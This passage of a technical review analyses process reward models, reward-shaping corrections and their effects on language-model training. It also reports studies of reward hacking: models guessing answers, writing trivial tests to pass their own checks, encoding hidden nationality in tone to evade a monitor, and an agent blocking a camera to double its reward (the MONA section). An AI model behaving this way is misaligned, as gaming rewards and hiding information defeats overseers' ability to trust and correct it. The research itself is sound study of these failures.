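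The failure comes from adding Q-values together. Using Q^π as Ψ for a single step, without summing, gives the correct policy gradient. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) defines its process rewards as Q-values, which is harmful only if the training code then adds them up.

Jia and colleagues present their theorem as a guarantee for the approach in *Rewarding Progress*. The theorem covers a policy that maximises the sum of the prover's advantages, but that approach's update credits each step with only its own advantage. The update favours the routine step in the earlier example even when the advantages are exact, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

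The theorem also allows for error. If the estimated advantages have a root-mean-square error of e on some test distribution, and the optimiser comes within ε of the best return under them, the loss in original return is at most

2H√C · e + ε,

where H is the number of steps. C is the largest ratio between how often any policy takes a particular step in a particular state and how often the test distribution contains it. For text, C is enormous. Some policy writes any given response with certainty, while the test distribution has to cover all of them, so C is at least the number of possible responses. With ten choices at each of ten steps, that is ten billion, and the bound is informative only if e is below one two-millionth. An estimator can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still leave a trained policy plenty of room to find its errors.

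Their main theorem has the same difficulty. It shows that learning from a fixed dataset with total rewards requires at most polynomially more data than learning with step rewards, when the dataset covers the relevant states and actions. In discussing preference training, they note that for token-level text this means covering whole responses, because the last state contains the entire response.

### Implicit process rewards

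Sampling continuations to measure progress takes a lot of compute, and a frozen estimator becomes less reliable as the policy changes. PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), avoids both problems. It learns token rewards from answer checks alone, using a parameterisation from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). In that earlier paper's experiments, extra training on step labels from Math-Shepherd brought no improvement.

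PRIME keeps two language models besides the policy. One is a reference model, π_ref, and the other is a reward model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of it. The reward for token yₜ is

r_φ(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ | y_<t) / π_ref(yₜ | y_<t)],

where y_<t is the text before the token and β is a scale factor, not the weight of a KL penalty. Cui and colleagues set it to 0.05. If π_φ gives a token twice the probability that π_ref does, the token earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

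The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

Σₜ r_φ(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)] = r_φ(y).

This total is a learned score for the complete response. For each batch, the answer checker labels the responses, and PRIME trains π_φ so that σ(r_φ(y)), where σ is the logistic function, predicts the label. PRIME needs no labels for individual tokens.

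With the outcome reward included, the return of a response is R(y) + r_φ(y). Suppose r_φ(y) = R(y) + c(x) + e(y), where c depends only on the prompt and e is the error in the learned outcome score. The return is then 2R(y) + c(x) + e(y), and the distortion is e(y). A wrong response outranks a correct one only if its r_φ is higher by more than 1. Splitting the score over more tokens doesn't change this, although the score itself has no bound.

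Cui and colleagues describe the method as potential-based shaping and conclude that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The token rewards are differences of a potential, as any token rewards on text are, but the final potential is the learned score r_φ(y). The conclusion would hold if that score had no error.

#### A comparison of both constructions

One of their experiments compares the invariant and the additive use of the same signal, though they present it as a comparison of value models with reward models. Let v(sₜ) be the sum of the token rewards before token t. Used as a value, the signal gives each token

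R(y) − v(sₜ),

which is exactly invariant shaping with a potential of zero at the end. Used as a reward, it gives

R(y) + r_φ(y) − v(sₜ).

The two differ only by r_φ(y), the learned score for the finished response. Average accuracy over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks was 36.0 per cent with plain REINFORCE (a basic policy gradient method with no baseline), 36.6 with the signal as a value, and 37.8 with the signal as a reward. Cui and colleagues also report that training reward was much higher when the signal was used as a reward.

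They conclude that process rewards work better than value models. The algebra suggests a narrower reading, since both versions contain the same token-by-token information and the additional gain came with a second score for the whole response. This learned score may help because it can separate two responses that the checker scores the same. The test results alone can't settle which reading is right, because they give only one figure per method and the gaps are about a point.

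#### Results and the need for updates

The main experiments used RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each response with the mean of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The 7-billion-parameter model started with an average accuracy of 28.8 per cent. After 240 training steps, it reached 36.9 per cent with outcome rewards and 41.0 per cent with PRIME, which scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks and the same on the other. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards in 40 per cent of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME needed about half the time. Its gains over outcome rewards were 1.7 points with GRPO and 3.6 points with PPO.

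PRIME also compared well with VinePPO, which estimates values by sampling continuations during training. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, PRIME took 1.2 hours to run 96 steps and reached 18.8 per cent accuracy, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours and reached 18.4 per cent.

The reward model had to be updated during training. Cui and colleagues trained one version in advance on 500,000 additional responses and then froze it. At first it ranked correct responses above wrong ones well, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. Reward models that kept learning from the policy's own responses improved. If the policy produces a wrong response with a high score, the checker labels it wrong and the next update lowers the score, so the error e(y) tends to shrink where the policy is exploiting it.

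The RLOO version adds another distortion by subtracting the other responses' average token reward from every token. A response of length L loses L times that average, so the deduction depends on length, as it does with the baselines in *DeepSeekMath* and PURE. If the average is 0.001, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5 more than one of 500 tokens, which is half the value of a correct answer. If the average is negative, longer responses gain more. Plain REINFORCE with PRIME still gained 1.8 points without this deduction, so the length effect can't explain the whole benefit.

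### Progress over an agent's turns

Agents act in turns, such as a search, a tool call or a click, so their steps have clearer boundaries than those in written reasoning. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the log-ratio to whole turns. It trains the reward model on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the sum of the turn rewards predicts which attempt is better. The method therefore also works when outcomes are graded on a scale, whereas the paper describes PRIME as limited to right-or-wrong outcomes. The turn rewards again add up to a learned score for the whole attempt, and errors in that score determine the distortion.

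*TACO* needs no reward model. Its agents answer questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. The training software gets a provisional answer before and after a tool call by inserting an answer marker and reading what the agent writes next. A checker scores each answer 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward for the call is the change in score, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one receives 2.

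Subtracting one score from the other guards against a simple exploit. If training rewards the sum of the two scores, the agent can increase its reward by writing an answer early, where the first probe can copy it. If training rewards the difference, an early answer raises both scores equally and adds no reward. In a controlled comparison on five visual benchmarks, average accuracy was 72.0 per cent with the difference and 67.5 per cent with the sum. Training with the sum produced the fastest improvement at the start but ended below standard GRPO.

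This comparison shows that rewarding the difference works better than rewarding the sum. It doesn't measure how much rewarding the difference improves on training without a probe reward, because the 67.5 per cent comes from a version that the probe reward misled.

*TACO* offers its invariance argument only as support for the form of the reward. Because the sum is incomplete, the agent receives more reward for being wrong before the call and right afterwards than for being right all along. If all eight attempts in a group end with the correct answer, their outcome rewards are equal and contribute nothing after normalisation. If four of them already had the answer before the call, their probe rewards are 0 and those of the other four are 2. After normalisation and weighting by 0.15, the four that had the answer early receive −0.15 and the others receive +0.15. Rewarding the text before the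 call for its own progress from the prompt would remove this incentive.

A second part of *TACO* decides which parts of an attempt receive the outcome advantage. If a tool call makes a correct answer wrong, the penalty applies to the call and the text after it, but not to the sound reasoning before it. If the answer was wrong before the call and stays wrong, the call is not penalized. *TACO* proves that this rule never reverses the sign of a token's outcome advantage, but the average over many attempts can still change sign. For example, a call that corrects one wrong answer in ten receives credit for the correction and no outcome penalty for the nine failures, regardless of the resources it used. The rule encourages the agent to keep trying tools on hard questions, which is its stated purpose, and removing it lowered average accuracy from 72.0 to 70.0 per cent.

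In practice, the agent did not become wasteful. Its responses shrank from about 720 to 640 tokens during training, and it answered faster than the other tool-using agents in the comparison. The low weight on the probe reward probably helped, as did having only one call in nearly all attempts. When an attempt contains several calls, *TACO* takes its second probe after the last one, so a useful search and a pointless one share a single reward. *TACO* names two other methods from 2026 that assign credit within longer interactions: Self-Induced Outcome Potential, which gives each turn a potential without a verifier, and HISR, which adjusts the rewards for segments of an attempt in hindsight.

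## Corrections that preserve the optimum for any process score

Exact progress rewards do not change the optimal policies because they estimate the chance of success and a checker supplies the final value. Many step scores measure something else, such as whether a step is correct or clearly written. Several methods convert any extra reward into one meant to leave the optimal policies unchanged. An early proof that such a conversion works contained an error. Later guarantees hold under stated conditions, one of which matters when the converted scores are used to update a language model.

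### Advice as a learned potential

A designer often knows which actions to encourage but can't write down a potential that encourages them. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, a paper from 2015, let the agent learn the potential. Write R†(s, a) for the reward the designer would like to add for taking action a in state s. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a), using −R† as the reward. It then receives the shaping reward

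F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the next action. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so F equals R† on average. The agent appears to get the designer's advice and the invariance guarantee together.

Subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state can't change which action is best, but this potential, Φ(s, a), depends on the action, so subtracting it can. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones only by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training, so initializing Φ to zero removes the difference.

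Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an action at time t, the sum of shaping rewards cancels down to the potential at that time, so

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

An accurate Φ equals the negative of the expected total of future advice, so subtracting Φ from Q adds that total to Q. The agent then maximises R + R†, the additive objective the method was meant to avoid.

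Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a four-cell grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Choosing the action with the highest Q′ + Φₜ corrects the error. With this change, the agent found the optimal policy under bad advice, but under good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. If the advice is always positive, Φ becomes more negative during training. The agent then adds back a more negative value than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended actions.

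Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ, where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. PIES sped up learning with good advice and reached the optimum with bad advice. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose a fast decay for the bad adviser and a slow one for the good adviser. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice has to guess the decay rate, as with Zhao and colleagues' decaying step scores.

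### Paying a bonus and deducting it later

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) deals with rewards that the training software generates to encourage exploration, such as a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Its method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives each bonus as usual and deducts the accumulated total at the last step, the same deduction that returned responses A and B to totals of 5 and 0. PBIM assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. From any step onwards, the remaining bonuses and the final deduction then add up to minus the sum of the earlier bonuses, which the current action can't affect.

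*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the longer paper that followed, argues that delaying the deduction makes the bonus useful, even though the agent always loses it in the end. The agent follows the bonus as a hint until it discovers the deduction. The designer therefore wants this discovery to come late, whereas Laud and DeJong wanted accurate feedback to arrive quickly. However, if every bonus is positive and the last step carries a large penalty, the agent may at first learn to avoid the states near the end of an episode, including the goal. A normalised version reduces this effect by subtracting a running average of past bonuses from each new one.

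*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also generalises the deduction. In generalised reward matching (GRM), a designer chooses a matching function m(t, i), the share of step i's bonus that the agent pays back at step t. The new bonus is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ_{i≤t} γ^(i−t) m(t, i) Fᵢ.

The factor γ^(i−t) enlarges late deductions to offset discounting. The optimum is guaranteed to stay the same if the shares for each bonus add up to 1, so that the deductions exactly cancel the bonus, and if no deduction comes before its bonus. PBIM is the case in which all deductions fall on the last step. Deducting each bonus at the step that earns it leaves no bonus. GRM can also deduct each bonus D steps later, or at the last step if that comes sooner. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimum.

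The choice of matching function strongly affects learning. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, with a bonus for visiting cells it had seen less often. The raw bonus can make it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal. With γ = 0.995 and the larger of two bonus weights, the agent averaged 62.0 steps per episode with the raw bonus, 51.2 with normalised PBIM and 35.7 with the bonus deducted one step later. The agent almost never reached the goal without a bonus or with unnormalised PBIM, even though PBIM is guaranteed to preserve the optimum.

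### Correcting only the harmful part

GRM removes every effect of the bonus on the return, including harmless ones. For example, a bonus that duplicates the original reward doubles every return without changing any ranking, but GRM would still cancel it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are preferred.

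ADOPS uses separate value estimates for the original reward (subscript E) and the bonus (subscript I). For a bonus F on a move from s to s′, it computes

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F.

Ω is the average combined value of state s minus the combined value of action a. If the action is worse than average under the original reward, ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a small positive number. This keeps the action's combined value below the average. Otherwise, ADOPS adds max(0, Ω), which keeps the combined value at or above the average.

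Suppose γ = 1, V_E = 0.5 and V_I = 2 in some state. One action has an original value of 0.4, a bonus of 0.9 and an expected 1.8 in later bonuses. Its combined value is 3.1, above the average of V_E + V_I = 2.5, so ADOPS lowers the bonus by 0.6 + ε. Another action has an original value of 0.6, a bonus of 0.1 and an expected 1.5 in later bonuses. ADOPS raises its combined value from 2.2 to 2.5.

The method does not require a fixed end to the episode, and the bonus may depend on later actions. Its proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Because the estimates are poor early in training, a variant called ADOPES starts with the raw bonus and gradually introduces the correction.

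Forbes and colleagues tested these methods with PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, using a bonus for unfamiliar screens. PBIM never scored a point. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, dividing the deduction by γ raised to the length of the episode made it about 10¹⁹ times as large, and the agent learned to stand still. The best GRM setting, with a delay of one step, scored significantly less than the raw bonus. PIES did well at first but declined as the weight of its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Zhao and colleagues' film-editing model didn't have this problem, perhaps because its outcome reward alone gave it enough to learn from.

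All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES. They also had higher average scores than the raw bonus, but only the difference for ADOPES was significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. The results support ADOPS as the best of the methods that preserve the optimum in this game, but they are only weak evidence that it improves on leaving the bonus uncorrected.

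### The same corrections for language models

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt GRM and ADOPS to PRMs. Language-model training uses γ = 1, which removes the exploding deductions. Their version of GRM replaces the score rₖ of step k with

rₖ − r̄,

where r̄ is the average step score of the same response. The differences from an average always add up to zero, so the return of every response is its outcome reward. For A and B the result is drastic. Every step of A scores 0.9 and every step of B scores 0.7, so all the corrected scores are zero.

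A response with uneven scores keeps some signal at individual steps. The table shows three deductions applied to a response with step scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Deduction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| All at the last step (PBIM) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −2.3 | 0 |
| One step later (GRM, D = 1) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
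| Average of the response | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The average includes scores for steps that the model has not yet written, so part of the later steps' scores is already subtracted from the first step's reward. The original GRM does not allow this. Forbes and colleagues state that they drop one of the conditions about future actions, presumably this one, and that the optimum stays the same. They are right for the total return, because the corrected scores always sum to zero.

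#### What ADOPS does to A and B

The language-model version of ADOPS needs no critic because it works with finished responses. It uses four quantities at each step: the step's own score F, the sum U of the later step scores in the same response, a tiny number ε, and U*, the highest step total of a correct response from that point on (or zero, if that total is negative). With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, ADOPS adds

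- min(0, 1 + U* − U − F − ε) to the score if the response is wrong,
- max(0, U* − U − F) if it is correct.

The 1 + U* in the upper line is the highest return a correct response can earn, and U + F is the wrong response's step total. The upper line therefore caps a wrong response's return just below that of the best correct response. The lower line raises each correct response's step total to that of the best one, so all correct responses tie.

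In the running example, a correct answer earns 5, so 5 replaces the 1. Let A be the best correct response, with U* = 3.6 at the prompt. B's first step scores 0.7, and its other twelve steps add up to 8.4. The correction at the first step is 5 + 3.6 − 8.4 − 0.7 − ε = −0.5 − ε, which lowers B's return from 9.1 to 8.6 − ε. A's return stays at 8.6. A correct response with four steps scored 0.5 each would gain 1.6 and also end at 8.6. Corrections at later steps could lower B's return further but never raise it.

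The correct answer is now optimal, but only by ε. Forbes and colleagues don't discuss how little that margin guarantees. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the outcome reward alone made A about 148 times as likely as B. With this correction at the first step, the two are almost equally likely. The correction also does little to help a model that can't reliably find the correct answer. If a serious attempt produces A 20 per cent of the time and otherwise a wrong response with a step total of 2.8, its average return is 0.2 × 8.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 3.96. A model that always writes B gets just under 8.6, which is only about half a point less than it would get without the cap.

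GRM doesn't have this weakness. Its returns equal the outcome rewards, so it changes neither the optimum under a KL penalty nor the ranking of all other policies.

#### The test on stored responses

Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on the VersaPRM dataset, which holds about 84,000 responses to 5,750 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. The dataset labels each step 1 (good) or −1 (poor) and marks each response right or wrong. For each prompt, they identified the response with the highest combined return. A wrong response that ties for the top counts as a false positive, and a correct response below the top counts as a false negative. The figures are percentages of all responses.

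| Step reward | False positives | False negatives | Correct, at the top | Wrong, below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 3.2 | 44.8 | 7.4 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 13.5 | 0.6 | 51.6 | 34.2 |
| GRM or ADOPS | 0 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The false negatives, at 44.8 per cent of responses, include about 86 per cent of the correct ones, but not all of them would reduce accuracy. A correct response counts as a false negative even if only other correct responses score higher. If one correct solution has eight good steps and another has five, the shorter one is a false negative, but a model that preferred the longer one would be no less accurate. The false positives are closer to reward hacking. They show that simply adding the labels often ranks a wrong answer first, though a percentage of responses doesn't show for how many prompts this happens.

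Delta's 13.5 per cent probably overstates its harm. As Gao and colleagues define it, Delta reduces the step total to the first step's score. A correct response therefore gets a reward of 2 if its first step is good and 0 if it is poor, while a wrong response with a good first step gets 1. A wrong response can rank first only if no correct response to the prompt has a good first step, and any correct response to that prompt is then a false negative. The dataset has about 500 false negatives under Delta, so a wrong response outranks a correct one in this way on at most about 500 prompts. With about 15 responses per prompt, those prompts could account for at most about 7,000 of the more than 11,000 false positives. Many of the others probably belong to prompts with no correct response in the dataset, where no reward could have put a correct answer first.

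GRM and ADOPS both get their zeros by construction. GRM gives every correct response a return of 1 and every wrong one a return of 0, so random labels would give the same result. ADOPS moves each return to the required side of the best correct one. The test shows that the raw labels create an incentive to hack, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to the corrected scores, because Forbes and colleagues ranked stored responses and trained no model.

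### Mean subtraction in the policy update

The effect of GRM's mean subtraction on training depends on how the corrected scores enter the update. None of the papers discussed here works this out, but it follows from the definitions. If every token receives the full return, the corrected scores cancel and Ψ = R, so the PRM has no effect, not even on the noise. The same is true in standard GRPO.

With reward-to-go, the tokens of step t in a response of K steps receive

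Ψ = R + Σ_{j≥t} (rⱼ − r̄) = R − Σ_{j<t} rⱼ + (t − 1) r̄.

The sum of earlier scores is a baseline if the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step. The last term is not a baseline, because r̄ depends on what the model writes from step t onwards. Reward-to-go can leave out earlier rewards only if later text doesn't affect them, but here r̄ is subtracted from each one. The update therefore favours continuations that raise the average score, and the factor t − 1 makes this effect stronger later in the response.

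We can also write the credit in terms of m = t − 1 earlier steps and n = K − m later ones, counting the current step among the later ones:

Ψ = R + (mn/K) × (average later score − average earlier score).

At step 21 of a 40-step response, m and n are both 20, so the factor is 10. A continuation whose steps score 0.1 higher on average therefore receives 1 more, which equals the reward for a correct answer in Forbes and colleagues' setting. If one continuation is correct with an average score of 0.7 and another is wrong with an average of 0.85, the wrong one receives 1.5 more for its steps and 1 less for its answer, so the update favours it by 0.5.

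Padding is rewarded again as well. Suppose the first ten steps average 0.5 and the model can write filler that scores 0.9. One filler step adds 0.36 to the eleventh step's credit, ten add 2.0 and forty add 3.2. The gain levels off at 4, unlike the gain from raw summation, but a correct answer earns only 1. Process-supervised GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* credits each token with the sum of the scores from its own step onwards, so using GRM's corrected scores in that algorithm without normalising them again would create this incentive.

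The original form of GRM avoids the problem because no step subtracts the score of a later step. If GRM subtracts all the scores at the last step, the credit at step t is R − Σ_{j<t} rⱼ. If it subtracts each score one step later, the credit is R − rₜ₋₁. Both differ from R only by a baseline. Forbes and colleagues drop the condition on later scores for language models, but that condition makes GRM safe with reward-to-go. A developer who wants to subtract the response's mean has to use full returns, but then the scores cancel and the PRM has no effect.

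Subtracting an average over several responses is a different operation. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* warns that absolute PRM scores can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and it centres the process bonus according to the outcome. Centring the bonuses of responses that share an outcome keeps the differences between them, so the process bonus can still change the optimum. The paper's accuracy gains are therefore not evidence for GRM.

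An exactly invariant correction can still influence training through a critic. In PPO with λ below 1, a deduction at the end of a long response has little direct weight in the advantages of early tokens. Until the critic learns to predict the deduction, those tokens receive their step scores almost uncorrected. PBIM relies on this temporary hint, but a bad PRM can mislead the model during the same period. GRPO has no critic, so the hint never appears. None of the papers discussed here trains a language model with PBIM, GRM or ADOPS. A useful experiment would compare the last-step deduction with mean subtraction using the same PRM, each under full returns and under reward-to-go, and track accuracy and the number of steps.

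## When the outcome reward is itself wrong

Invariant corrections preserve whichever policies are optimal under the outcome reward. If an answer check gives full reward to a lucky guess, guessing remains optimal no matter how low a PRM scores it. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that a flawed proxy can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Suppose a model can write two responses to a problem: D, which derives the answer, and G, which guesses it and checks only that it looks plausible. Both answers are correct, so both earn 1, and an invariant term adds the same total to each. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of all correct responses to the prompt by the same factor, so guesses make up the same share of correct responses as they did in the reference model. If the reference model writes G three times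 as often as D, the optimal policy does too.

An additive step score can break the tie. If D's weighted step total is 0.2 higher than G's and β is 0.1, the odds of D over G rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The optimal policy then writes D about 2.5 times as often as G.

The outcome reward can also favour guessing. Suppose that, on a set of hard problems, guessing succeeds 60 per cent of the time and attempting a derivation succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Guessing then has an expected reward 0.2 higher, and every policy-invariant shaping term preserves that gap. Additive step rewards reverse the preference only if the average weighted step total for derivations exceeds that for guesses by more than 0.2. Step rewards put response B ahead of response A in the same way, although in that example the outcome reward was right and the step scores were wrong.

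Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the problem with a simple formula. Let q be the share of responses with valid reasoning and ε the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. The expected outcome reward is then roughly

q + ε(1 − q) = (1 − ε)q + ε.

They argue that the term ε(1 − q) reinforces flawed reasoning. But the total reward still rises with q whenever ε is below 1, so the best policy under this formula always reasons validly. The formula assumes that valid reasoning always reaches the answer. In practice, a language model may fail to complete a derivation, so guessing earns more reward whenever it succeeds more often than attempting one.

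### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model reached a correct answer through a wrong step. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version imitated complete human solutions, which is a form of process feedback. Another was trained on those of its own sampled solutions that had correct answers, so it learned from outcomes alone. Human annotators then checked every step in a sample of 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

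In the table, each model writes 96 solutions per problem, and the final one is selected either by taking the most common answer or by using a learned scorer. The scorer was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
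| Correct final answers | Most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Learned scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Correct final answers | Learned scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Learned scorer's ratings | Learned scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 |

The two kinds of feedback produced similar answers, but outcome feedback led to more reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers. In one such solution, the model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

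The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent figure would be 7.9 per cent if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7 per cent if one were enough. For the model that imitated human solutions, the range is 4.8 to 18.0 per cent. That model also had human-written steps to copy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding steps in reinforcement learning.

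The last row is more surprising because the scorer learned only from answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85 per cent) than with the answer labels (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer. Because the scorer's mistakes in predicting correctness tended to favour sound steps, training on its ratings more than halved the reasoning errors compared with training on the answers themselves.

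They caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so they expect a larger gap between process and outcome feedback in other domains. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may receive higher satisfaction ratings as a result.

#### Shortcuts in current models

Far stronger models also reach correct answers without deriving them. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They count a correct solution as a hack if guessing, searching or recall replaces the step the problem is supposed to test. The share of correct answers that a panel of language models flagged as hacks ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1.

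In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it matched the stated metal content of 81 per cent, but never calculated the metal content of the alternatives. An answer check gives this solution full marks, although the reasoning doesn't rule out other salts.

Some of the flagged shortcuts are sound. Another problem asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes whose product matched. The match proves the answer, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues still call this a hack because the search replaced the intended number theory. A developer who wants correct, justified answers has no reason to discourage this method, so the outcome reward is wrong here only if the developer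 wants to teach that number theory.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome-based training encourages shortcuts, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, and the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer was derived or guessed. They ran no training experiment to test this, and their comparison of model versions gives it little support. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent over three versions of GPT, and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent over three versions of Gemini. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent over three versions, then rose to 35.2 per cent in the fourth. Successive versions differ in many ways besides the amount of outcome-based training, so these trends can't refute the conjecture either.

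A prompting experiment gives better evidence that guessing raises accuracy on hard problems. Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models gave up on 22.5 per cent of problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. If the models had been able to derive the answers they were guessing, this share should have risen. It did rise on contest mathematics, from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent with a milder instruction, so the models had been taking shortcuts they didn't need on those easier problems. A reward for derivation could plausibly help there without lowering accuracy, but on the hardest problems it would initially reduce the number of correct answers.

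### Approval in place of consequences

Some shortcuts take several steps. An early action makes a later reward easier to earn, and neither action looks wrong by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a training method for this case, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, rates how useful each step seems for the rest of the task. The agent's credit for step k is

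Ψ = rₖ + aₖ,

where rₖ is the immediate reward for the step and aₖ is the overseer's approval. This is immediate credit, used here to block a particular incentive. The reward from a later exploit never reaches the step that set it up, so training doesn't reinforce the set-up.

The overseer has to base the approval on their expectations, without using what actually followed. If aₖ were instead the ideal shaping reward for the flawed outcome reward, γV*(s′) − V*(s), an agent looking one step ahead would learn the same exploits as an agent that planned the whole episode. MONA changes the optimum because the overseer doesn't foresee those exploits, or wouldn't approve of them.

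Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes test cases for a programming task and then writes the program. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how much of the task they cover. The program's reward depends on how many of these tests it passes.

Suppose easy and thorough tests both receive a rating of 1, and the program passes all of the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the easy tests a return of 2 and the thorough tests 1.6. With MONA, both choices earn 1 at the test-writing step, so the model has no incentive to make its tests either easy or thorough, and which kind it writes depends on its existing habits.

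In ten runs with each method, ordinary training led to trivial tests, high training rewards and programs that failed a separate set of good tests. MONA led to lower training rewards but better programs. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and acknowledge that this may have affected what it explored.

Another environment tests whether a model can pass hidden information from one step to the next. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality.

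With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then decided accordingly. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality. With MONA, the score stayed near the best possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to performance. The monitor did not cause the concealment, since the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid nationality in the tone when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty in one experiment.

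In the last environment, a grid world, an agent earns a reward for each block it pushes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera records a block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses one block to obstruct the camera, then pushes both blocks into the hole and collects the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

#### What approval can't provide

The grid world also shows a drawback of MONA. An agent that considered only the next step solved the task when approval was accurate. With noisier approval, the agent had to consider rewards further ahead to succeed, but looking too far ahead brought back the exploit.

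An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would have had no reason to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

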